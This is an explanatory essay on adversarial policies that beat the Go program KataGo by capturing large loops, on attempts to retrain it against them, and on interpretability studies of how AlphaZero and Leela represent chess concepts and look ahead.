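| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this KataGo network surpasses the best human players at around 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so more search is not a practical solution. They also let KataGo search for a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

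### Beginners, other programs and human experts

Although the adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, it is a poor Go player. A member of the team who was new to Go beat it as both Black and White. It ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level, over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server.

One of KataGo's early networks also resisted the attack better than the strong one did. In games from partway through the adversary's training, the early network often made defensive captures when it didn't need to, as beginners often do, and this habit sometimes happened to save the group in danger. A stronger network skips such moves because it can usually tell when a group is safe, so it is vulnerable when that judgement is wrong.

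The weakness is not specific to KataGo. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another Go program, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary's search also still modelled its opponent as KataGo, so it kept predicting the wrong replies.

People can use the adversary's strategy more flexibly than the adversary does. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player on the team, studied its games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on the server, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since beaten several more Go programs the same way.

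### Counting liberties around a loop

In a LessWrong discussion, *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's author David Wu suggested that its network learned a method of counting liberties that works unless the group contains a large loop. In a convolutional network, such a count has to travel through the group one step at a time. Let *a<sub>i</sub>* be the number of liberties next to stone *i*. A simple version of the method passes these numbers along the group:

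$$m_{i\to j}^{(t+1)} = a_i + \sum_{k\neq j} m_{k\to i}^{(t)}$$

Here *m<sub>i→j</sub>* is the number passed from stone *i* to its neighbour *j*, *t* is the step, and *k* runs over the other stones of the group next to *i*. All the numbers start at 0. A stone's total is its own liberty count plus the numbers it receives from its neighbours.

Three stones in a row, away from other stones, have 3, 2 and 3 liberties. The middle stone adds the 3 it receives from each side to its own 2, which gives the correct total of 8. The method works for any group that branches like a tree, because each number can reach a given stone by only one route. An empty point that touches two stones of the group would need a correction. In a ring, the numbers keep going round, so each stone counts the same liberties repeatedly. If a ring of 20 stones has three liberties in all, after 40 steps each stone has received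 that total twice from each direction, and its count is at least 12. A group that is about to run out of liberties therefore looks safe.

Wu's best evidence comes from edited positions. When he broke the loop but left the small group inside it surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. Wang and colleagues made similar but minimal edits. In a position from a real game, they opened the loop by changing the colour of one stone. This changed the score by at most one point and left every group's liberties and prospects the same, but many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions completely differently. So the error is caused by the loop itself rather than by the general strangeness of the adversary's play.

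These edits do not show that the network miscounts liberties in the way Wu describes. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo receives liberty counts in its input. The network must therefore either override those correct counts or misjudge something related, such as how many liberties the group could gain later. Wu put his confidence in the general explanation at over 70%.

He also suggested that training had not corrected the error because such positions are rare. He estimated that large loops whose survival is uncertain occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so a method that fails on them is still right almost all the time. Self-play probably makes the error harder to correct. When both sides use the same network and it rates a loop as safe, the search is unlikely to attack the loop, and few games end in a way that contradicts the rating.

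Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether convolution causes the weakness by training a Go program with a transformer instead of a convolutional network. The program reached a professional level and won two of three games against professionals. Wang and colleagues' original adversary still beat it in 2.5% of games, and a version with further training won 78%, although the transformer was searching 65,536 positions per move. Convolution is therefore not necessary for the weakness. The transformer may learn the same faulty method because loops are just as rare in its own games, or it may fail in some other way.

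The type of network may still make some difference. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers and judges circular groups better than a purely convolutional one. Tseng and colleagues note that the mixed network remains vulnerable.

### Retraining and other defences

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with dangerous loops. He chose them by hand from the adversary's games and included contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as people found more kinds of loop. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of games against KataGo's newest network without search, down from 100%. But after further training against the new networks, the adversary won 47%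 of games at 4,096 visits. It still captured loops, but built them along the side of the board instead of in a corner.

Tseng and colleagues repeated the attack on later networks, which had trained on loops for longer. They also tried a more intensive defence, with nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary, and the rest were ordinary self-play. The table gives the win rates of the new adversaries, with the 2022 network for comparison.

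| Network | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original loop attack | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Loops along the side | – | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New loop attack | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger, longer loops | – | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% |
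| KataGo after nine rounds | "Atari" attack | 81% | 4% | – |
| Transformer | Adapted loop attack | – | – | 78% |

The nine rounds of retraining left KataGo weaker at ordinary Go and still vulnerable to loops. At 4,096 visits, the 2022 network won 66% of its games against the retrained network. No published test appears to cover KataGo networks from 2025 or 2026, and it is unknown whether longer retraining has removed this vulnerability.

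The atari attack is named after stones with a single liberty, which the adversary scatters over the board. It too ends with the capture of a loop. Tseng and colleagues started training this adversary from an early one that did not use loops, so it rediscovered them independently.

The gift attack is the only one in the table that does not use a loop. KataGo gives away two stones to capture one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. Meanwhile, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. Wu found that the network's predictions for these positions hardly depended on which version of the repetition rule was in force, even though the input marks the moves that the rule forbids. The same shape is usually harmless in ordinary games, so the network may have learned that it is always harmless.

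The gift attack's trap is only two or three moves deep, so limited foresight does not explain it well. One reader suggested that explanation for the gift and atari attacks in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence results, on the grounds that they delay the disaster until it is too many moves away for the network to detect. Distance matters more for loops. Wang and colleagues compared games that KataGo lost with fewer and more visits, and measured how many moves separated its last chance to save the group from the capture. The average was 6.4 moves in the games with fewer visits and 8.4 in those with ten million, so the adversary had learned to set deeper traps for a deeper search. Eight moves is still not far for a search of ten million positions, so the search probably misses the danger because the network misjudges the positions along the way.

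### Small changes to a position

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan and colleagues edited positions instead of training an opponent. They added one or two stones that made no real difference to the game and looked for cases where a program then chose an obviously bad move. With two added stones and KataGo running 50 simulations per move, they found such cases in 58% of a set of games that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had played against itself. Amateur players checked the examples and confirmed that KataGo's move was clearly inferior in 90% of them.

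A player who judged positions by a few general heuristics should not change a good move to a losing one because of an irrelevant stone. But the 58% does not measure how often irrelevant stones cause errors, because Lan and colleagues searched for pairs that worked, and a position with 200 empty points has nearly 20,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues also object that the input is unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the board, and the added stones imply that KataGo had just chosen a seemingly poor move.

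Wang and colleagues built a position that tests a short rule more directly. Black has several groups in columns and wins by connecting them all. The rule is that if White plays between two groups, Black connects those two, and otherwise Black connects any two. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time. This does not show that KataGo lacks the rule, because one mistake loses the game. If Black had to connect correctly 20 times in a row, an error rate of 2.5% per move would produce that result.

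### A rule with the wrong boundary, or patterns with a gap?

The LessWrong post that started the discussion, later retitled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, described two possibilities. KataGo may almost have the right concepts, with one or two bugs that retraining could remove, or it may have so many small errors that a new adversary can always find another.

The original failure looks like a single rule applied too widely. It occurs in different parts of the board and in several programs, and changing one stone can make it disappear. Pelrine was able to learn from game records how to cause it, and then did so with moves of his own. If KataGo relied on memorised positions, it would play badly after the adversary's bad opening moves, which lead to positions it has hardly ever encountered. Yet it plays well enough in them to build a winning lead. Something it learned from ordinary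 games carries over to these positions, but fails when a loop appears.

Retraining seems to have taught KataGo a stock of local patterns rather than a correct general rule. Such a rule should have made it safe against loops of every shape, but an adversary could start winning again by moving the loop to the side of the board or making it longer. In the nine-round experiment, the successive attacks differed mainly in the size and position of the loop and in the shape of the small group inside it. Tseng and colleagues report that these differences hardly matter to a person, who can defend against all the attacks by capturing the inner group in time. Similarly, practice on some blocked chess positions barely helped Zahavy and colleagues' AlphaZero with Penrose's.

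KataGo learned more than the exact positions it practised. It resisted the original adversary in new games, and at 4,096 visits the nine-round network lost only 4% of games to the atari adversary, which it had not trained against. Some of its protection therefore carried over to a new kind of loop, unless the atari adversary just needed more training.

The win rates also understate KataGo's knowledge of loops, because an adversary searches for failures. If retraining had taught KataGo to judge 95% of new loops correctly, an adversary could still win most of its games by building the other 5%. To measure how well the learning carries over to new types of loop, researchers would have to retrain KataGo on some types and test it on random examples of the others. Until someone does this, the most plausible account is that KataGo has a broad rule that works for nearly all ordinary groups, and retraining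 has added local patterns for certain loops without correcting the rule.

KataGo's developers had already repaired another weakness case by case. The "flying dagger" is a corner opening so complicated that a player has to find several unusual moves to avoid a disadvantage, and Go programs often made mistakes in it. Wu added a large collection of its variations to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer without these variations. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with records of the transformer's games, reports that the weakness appeared to have returned when the professional Ryan Li played this opening against the transformer.

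## Do the networks contain concepts that people can state and learn?

AlphaZero's chess network contains many concepts that people had already named, such as material and mobility. Four grandmasters also seem to have learned some other concepts from the network by studying its moves. Most of what its later layers compute remains unexplained. This evidence comes largely from activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Wu instead had to use the positions that KataGo got wrong to infer how it evaluates loops.

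### Linear probes

A probe is a small model that reads a given piece of information from a network's activations. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, used probes to look for human chess concepts. AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 256 numbers for every square, or 16,384 in all. If *z* is the output of one block, the probe's estimate of a concept is a weighted sum:

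$$g(z) = w^{\top} z + b$$

McGrath and colleagues chose the weights *w* and the constant *b* to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(g(z_n) - c_n\big)^2 + \lambda\big(\lVert w\rVert_1 + |b|\big)$$

where *c<sub>n</sub>* is the true value of the concept in position *n*. The first term measures the error. The second adds up the sizes of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small share of the activations. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts the sum into a probability. Each probe trained on up to 100,000 positions from human games, and its score came from separate test positions. For concepts with a numerical value, the score was

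$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (c_n - g(z_n))^2}{\sum_n (c_n - \bar{c})^2}$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average, *c̄*.

The board already determines every concept, so the network cannot add information, but it can make a concept easier for a probe to read. A bishop can capture a queen only if the squares between them are empty, and no weighted sum of the pieces' locations can express that condition. If a probe fails on the input but succeeds after the fifth block, the first five blocks have put the concept into a form the probe can read. McGrath and colleagues also probed untrained networks, which shows how much of the improvement comes from training.

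A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept to choose moves. Later layers may not use it, or the probe may be detecting something else that usually occurs with the concept.

The probe may also do the generalising itself. Suppose a network has 64 separate detectors, each of which responds when the enemy queen can be captured on one particular square. A probe that adds up their outputs will detect a single general concept, although the network has only the 64 local detectors. The penalty on the probe's weights discourages such sums but does not prevent them.

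### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues probed for the components of Stockfish 8's evaluation function and 116 concepts of their own, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. They report in the preprint that probes for Stockfish's complete evaluation reached an *r*² above 0.75 from the tenth block onwards once the network had trained for 64,000 of its million steps. Many other concepts followed a similar pattern. Probes read them poorly until about 32,000 steps, after which scores rose quickly through the first ten blocks and then levelled off. The exception was whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move, for which scores kept rising through the whole network. A second training run gave much the same results.

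The result for material is the best evidence here of a compact general concept. The difference in material can be computed from the input as a simple sum over all the squares, but the penalty stops a probe from using that many weights. After training, a probe can recover the difference from the later blocks, so the network must have gathered it into relatively few activations. It is not obvious why a network made up only of separate local patterns would do this.

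Other concepts became harder to read in later blocks. Scores for Stockfish's measure of threats, for example, peaked early in the network and then fell sharply. The network may use this information in an intermediate step and then discard it, or convert it into a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. A few concepts, mostly about pawns, were hard to read in every block. McGrath and colleagues suspect the penalty is partly responsible, since information about pawns is spread over many squares.

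In the 12 positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's evaluation most overrated White, White could capture Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange. Shannon's formula fails in the same situation, and Stockfish relies on its search to finish the exchange before it evaluates. In these cases the network's activations reflected something that Stockfish's formula leaves out, so an *r*² below 1 does not always mean that the network lacks a concept.

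Kramnik compared versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he saw the other results. He thought that the version at 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely, and it lost all 100 games to the version at 32,000 steps. He next noticed an improvement in king safety. Opening play also changed abruptly, and the network adopted 1. e4 as a sensible first move within about 1% of its training time. This looks more like learning broad ideas than steadily accumulating cases. But once the network has learned what the pieces are worth, it might also become able to learn many local patterns at the same time.

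Some opening knowledge does look like memorised positions. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5, strong players consider 3...a6 and 3...Nf6 about equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times. Two networks gave 3...a6 a probability of 86% or more, and the other two gave 3...Nf6 at least 89%. General heuristics that all four networks share cannot explain such strong, opposite preferences. Each network must have learned a preference specific to this position or to a small family of positions around it.

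### Piece values and the value network

To connect the concepts with AlphaZero's evaluations, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the value network's output *v* from a short formula:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w^{\top} c + b)$$

In the first version, *c* lists the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The function tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. If a rook has a weight of 1, for example, an extra rook alone would give a prediction of about 0.76. The fitted weights came close to the usual piece values after about 128,000 training steps.

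In the second version, *c* contains six of Stockfish's measures. Material had the most influence early in training, while king safety, mobility and threats became important from about 32,000 steps. Imbalance, which scores particular combinations of pieces, ended up with a weight close to zero.

These weights are limited evidence of general heuristics. An extra queen usually wins, so any accurate predictor of results would produce similar weights, even a giant table of memorised positions. The weights also show only the relative importance of the concepts, not how much of the evaluation the formula reproduces. The formula gives the same value to any two positions with the same scores on all six measures, so it must miss any other differences between them.

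### Factors that nobody has explained

A probe can find only concepts that someone thought to look for. McGrath and colleagues therefore also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which looks for recurring combinations of activations without being given any concepts. The method approximates the 256 numbers for each square as a sum of 36 factors:

$$z_{\text{square}} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{36} \omega_k f_k, \qquad \omega_k \ge 0,\; f_k \ge 0$$

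The factors *f<sub>k</sub>* are the same for every square and position, but the weights *ω<sub>k</sub>* vary. Each of the 20 blocks had 36 factors, so there were 720 to interpret.

Some factors were easy to recognise. One in the first block marks diagonal moves of up to three squares, and one in the third counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square. Another seems to mark good moves for the player whose turn it is. But most factors in later blocks remain unexplained. They could be local patterns, or general concepts that people have no name for. Some may be artefacts of the method, since there is no particular reason why 36 should be the right number of factors.

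McGrath and colleagues also examined individual activations across 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. One activation for the square e4 is associated with a pair of opposing pawns in the centre in all 20 blocks. Another is associated with an enemy bishop in the early blocks, then with an enemy pawn on e4, and finally with a knight on c3 that attacks e4. These look like local patterns, although AlphaZero's convolutional filters can recognise a similar arrangement elsewhere on the board.

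### Does the network use these concepts?

Researchers can test for a concept in a network's play as well as in its activations. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) does both for an AlphaZero network trained on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. It adapts tests from research on language models to a 9 × 9 board and distinguishes short-term from long-term concepts.

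Beginners in Hex learn early about the bridge, which is two stones of the same colour that share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the owner can connect the stones by taking the other. A probe could detect that a network represents a bridge even if the network doesn't take the second cell when the opponent takes the first. Only a test of its moves would reveal this failure. The bridge also shows that a local pattern can be compact, because one sentence describes every bridge on the board.

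A more direct test is to change the activations and see whether the network's choice of move changes. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, did this with AlphaZero's chess network. They represented each concept by a vector *v*, a direction in the space of activations, and pushed the activations *z* towards it:

$$\tilde{z} = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\,v$$

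where α and β control the strength of the push. They used a set of test positions grouped by strategic theme, with 100 positions per theme. Pushing towards a theme's vector could make the policy network choose a correct move more often, and the most accurate vectors helped most. So the network's choices do depend on at least some of these directions. The test does not show how much of its ordinary play they account for.

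### Extracting new concepts

Schut and colleagues mainly wanted to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They published the final version of this work as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). Their method uses the search tree to find plans that AlphaZero prefers, then looks for a direction in the activations that distinguishes those plans from worse ones:

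1. They collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two late versions of its network, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. This favours knowledge that the network acquired late in training.
2. They ran a search from each position and compared the best line with worse lines from the same tree.
3. They looked for the vector with the smallest total weight that gives the best line a score at least as high as the worse lines at every step:

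$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for all } t, j$$

Here *z<sub>t</sub>*<sup>+</sup> is the network's activations *t* plies into the best line, and *z<sub>t,j</sub>*<sup>−</sup> is the same for a worse line that branches off at ply *j*. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. A vector of zeros satisfies these conditions as written, so the computation must also require some minimum difference.

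4. They searched for other positions in which the same vector separates good lines from bad. These positions, called prototypes, became the teaching examples.

With lines of at most ten plies, a single position gives only a few dozen inequalities, while the vector has thousands of entries, so some vector will nearly always fit, whether or not it represents anything general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their candidate concepts were already known to people or applied to only one position, so they used two filters.

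The first filter tested whether another network, the student, could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final network's first choice in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. This requirement removed 97.6% of the concepts. Schut and colleagues trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others. It improved faster than a student that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training.

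Memorised positions cannot explain this success in new positions. But the students that trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than the students that trained on random positions did. So the prototypes may be good training material in general, as well as examples of a particular concept.

The second filter tests for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions in which the activations varied for each set. They kept a concept if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector better than the same number of directions from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Because the test compares only games, an idea that grandmasters know but rarely play could pass it.

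Together the filters kept fewer than 2% of the candidates. Many of the rest may have been ordinary chess knowledge that earlier versions of AlphaZero already had, so they were not necessarily memorised positions or local patterns. But the filters favour compact knowledge, because they select concepts that a student can learn from a small set of examples. We therefore can't use the surviving concepts to estimate how much of the network's knowledge is compact.

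### Teaching grandmasters

The 2023 version names the four grandmasters who took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. Schut and colleagues randomly assigned puzzles to the first or last stage and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

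| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error appears to be too small, because 13 whole-number changes with this average and this mix of rises and falls must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard errors above zero rather than seven, which is still reasonable evidence of an improvement, but much weaker.

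The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. All four players studied AlphaZero's lines, so there was no control group to show how much they would have improved otherwise. Schut and colleagues say the study may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. They describe the result as a proof of concept because the sample was small. A better test would give some players final puzzles based on concepts they had not studied. If those players improved just as much, they would have learned something about AlphaZero's style rather than the particular concepts.

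A player may also find a good move without matching AlphaZero's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero pushed a pawn to force a draw. The grandmaster objected that other moves also drew without risk and gave a human opponent more chances to go wrong. In the final stage, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which counted as a failure.

### Learning a concept without being able to state it

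One concept involves improving one's own pieces and restricting the opponent's, while exploiting tactical weaknesses. In one of its puzzles, AlphaZero attacks a knight with its bishop, provoking a pawn move to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The grandmaster who studied this concept had put the bishop on e3 at once. The pawn move matters because in one line White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which works only if the pawn on h6 has weakened Black's king. In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn advance in front of its own king. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before studying it and two of four new ones afterwards.

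Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear exactly what these examples have in common. The grandmaster may have learned the concept without anyone being able to state it.

If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, the lessons were very short. At 143 bits per position and five per move, four positions with 40 moves of analysis each come to under 1,400 bits, a tiny amount compared with the network's 883 million. But a beginner would learn almost nothing from the same four examples, because the grandmasters were adding to tens of thousands of patterns they already knew. In terms of description length, the lesson shows at most that

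$$K(\text{concept} \mid \text{what a grandmaster knows})$$

is small, where the bar means "given". The concept could be a general heuristic that anyone could state if they found the right words, or it could be a short instruction for combining many local patterns.

It is also unclear how much the grandmasters learned from the network itself, because the puzzle solutions came from AlphaZero's full search, and some depended on long variations that its policy network might not have found alone. The 2023 version suggests that AlphaZero and people often have the same ideas but differ about when to apply them, with AlphaZero giving less weight to material and more to space and active pieces. If so, much of its advantage may come from many judgements about which idea matters in which position. Those judgements might have no short description as a whole, even if each idea is easy to teach.

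## Do the networks calculate ahead or match patterns?

Leela's policy network does not try out moves, but in some sharp tactical positions it represents moves that the player will make later and uses them to choose the current move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reported this in 2024, and later experiments support it. Researchers still dispute how the network arrives at those future moves. It may have learned a general procedure, a small version of the calculation that MCTS does outside the network. Or it may recognise a very large number of familiar tactics, each a few moves long, which would count as matching local patterns.

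### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues studied the T82 network, which they retrained slightly so that it needed only the current position. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions last at least three moves. The player makes the first and third moves, and the opponent makes the second.

A network can solve many puzzles without looking ahead, so the researchers used a much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, to remove the easy ones. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10% and T82 gave each at least 50%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because the third move can't be predicted if the reply is uncertain. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

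In one of the selected puzzles, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with the pawn in front of the king, which opens the h-file, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Sacrifices like this are common in the selected puzzles. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of them, compared with 47% before the selection. The results therefore describe unusual positions, and Jenner has said the same mechanisms seem much less common in random ones.

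### Activation patching

T82 keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each square of the board and updates all the lists in every layer. At the end, the probability of a move depends on the lists for just two squares, the one that the piece leaves and the one where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network stores future moves on their squares too, and tested this with a method called activation patching:

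1. They changed each puzzle slightly, by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They looked for a change that cut T82's probability for the correct first move to below 10% but hardly affected the weak network's choice.
2. They ran T82 on the changed position and saved its activations.
3. They ran it on the original position, but in one layer they replaced the numbers for one square with the saved ones.
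4. They measured how far this lowered the log odds of the correct move:

$$\text{log odds} = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is the move's probability. A large fall means that the replaced numbers contained information the network needed.

Replacing the numbers for the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the effect of the 61 squares other than the changed square and the landing squares of the player's two moves. The most influential of these in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

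The square that matters most also changes from layer to layer. In the example, the early layers depend most on h6, where the researchers changed the board. The middle layers depend most on h4, where the rook will give checkmate, and the late layers on g6, where the knight moves now. The same sequence appears in the averages over all puzzles.

The opponent's reply had no comparable effect of its own. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles for the network to need much information about it.

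### Following the information between squares

Squares exchange information through attention heads, of which T82 has 24 in each layer. A head computes a weight *A<sub>ij</sub>* for every pair of squares and passes

$$\sum_{j} A_{ij}\, u_j$$

to square *i*, where *u<sub>j</sub>* depends on the activations of square *j*. There are 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per head, and about 1.5 million in the whole network.

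Jenner and colleagues patched one head at a time and found that L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. When they set only this weight to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

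This result depends on the kind of puzzle. When the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, the other 4,095 weights together matter more than this one. L12H12 therefore seems to help mainly with sacrifices that the opponent accepts.

In other heads, the weights connect squares that a particular piece can move between. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move, the network might use the rook heads to compute what the rook will attack from its new square. To test this, they blocked all information leaving that square through the rook heads, except to the square the rook came from. They did the same for knights and bishops, using only puzzles with solutions longer than three moves. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking heads for the wrong piece, or blocking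 a random square, had little effect.

The knight, bishop and rook heads are probably the best evidence here of general mechanisms. A rook attacks along ranks and files in every position, so a head that represents this can be used in many tactics. But a network that recognised familiar tactics would also need to represent which squares a rook attacks, so the heads do not show that the network works through the moves in order.

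### A probe for the third move

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to read the third move from the activations. Linear probes, like those that McGrath and colleagues used for chess concepts, examine one set of activations at a time. This one compares two squares, as L12H12 does. Given the landing square *a* of the first move, it estimates the probability that the third move lands on square *y*:

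$$\Pr(y \mid a) = \frac{\exp\big((U h_y)\cdot(V h_a)\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big((U h_k)\cdot(V h_a)\big)}$$

Here *h<sub>y</sub>* is the list of activations for square *y*, the sum covers all 64 squares, and training sets the matrices *U* and *V*. A second probe of the same form then finds the square the piece moves from.

After training on 70% of the puzzles, the probe used activations from layer 12 to predict the correct landing square in 92% of the rest. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy of the network, so training must have made the third move much easier to read from the activations. However, the puzzles all have one clear continuation that T82 plays correctly, so the 92% figure doesn't measure how often the network represents a future move in ordinary positions.

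None of these experiments tests whether the network compares several lines of play. Jenner and colleagues reserve the word "search" for such comparisons and claim only "look-ahead", meaning that the network uses future moves along one line.

### The objection from familiar tactics

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), a LessWrong post by the user p.b., argues that all these findings also fit a network that recognises tactics several moves long. In an earlier exchange with Jenner, p.b. had illustrated this with the knight sacrifice on g6. A network could learn that the sacrifice often works when the black king is on h8, White covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. It could then learn the exceptions one by one, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4.

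A network that only recognised familiar tactics would also need to represent whether the rook could move to h4. Patching its activations at h4 would therefore make its choice of move worse, and a probe could find the rook move in its activations. On this view, the experiments show which information the network uses but not how it obtained it. A network that looked ahead would find the bishop's defence by following the moves, even if no training position had contained it, whereas one that only recognised familiar tactics would miss it until it had trained on enough examples.

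Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between these extremes. A network could learn the sacrifice only for these exact squares, or also for the mirror image with the king on a8. It could learn that the pawn on h7 is effectively pinned, which would also help it judge captures on g6 by other pieces. More steps like these would lead to a very general algorithm. Jenner guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, partly because the same attention heads work in a wide range of positions.

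p.b. argues that recognising a pattern, however broad, is a different process from calculating, because a person who calculates goes through the moves in order and can discover something that past experience would not have suggested.

### A test on composed problems

To test the idea, p.b. collected 193,704 chess problems from the website of a German association for chess composition. Composers design such problems to be hard to guess, and the positions often look unlike those from games. p.b. removed problems with invented rules, checked solutions with Stockfish and kept only positions with a single winning move, which left 1,895. In 1,274 of these, White could force checkmate in fewer than ten moves.

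Leela's policy network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. It solved longer checkmates more often than short ones, although it should have done better on the short ones if it had been calculating. The value network gave White an average winning chance of about 40% in the checkmates that the policy network solved and 30% in those it missed. A person who had found a forced checkmate would be sure of winning. Even in solved problems, the average winning chance fell to about zero when White was far behind in material.

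The low winning chances are good evidence that the network seldom calculates these problems to the end. The effect of length is harder to interpret. As p.b. points out, short problems probably have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer moves in which to do something clever. Such moves would be harder to guess, which could hide some benefit from look-ahead.

In the comments under the post, Jenner suggested that the problems were so hard that Leela often picked the right first move because it looked natural, without calculating why it worked. Jenner and colleagues had used the weak network to exclude such cases. p.b. replied that if the test had left out problems a weak network can solve, people would have complained instead that it was biased against Leela.

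Jenner and p.b. ended up disagreeing less than the titles of their posts suggest. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. p.b. accepted that the results were consistent with look-ahead occasionally helping, but thought they ruled out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of Leela's skill. The results do not rule it out for ordinary games, because they come from composed problems, which are rare and extreme positions.

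### How far ahead does the effect reach?

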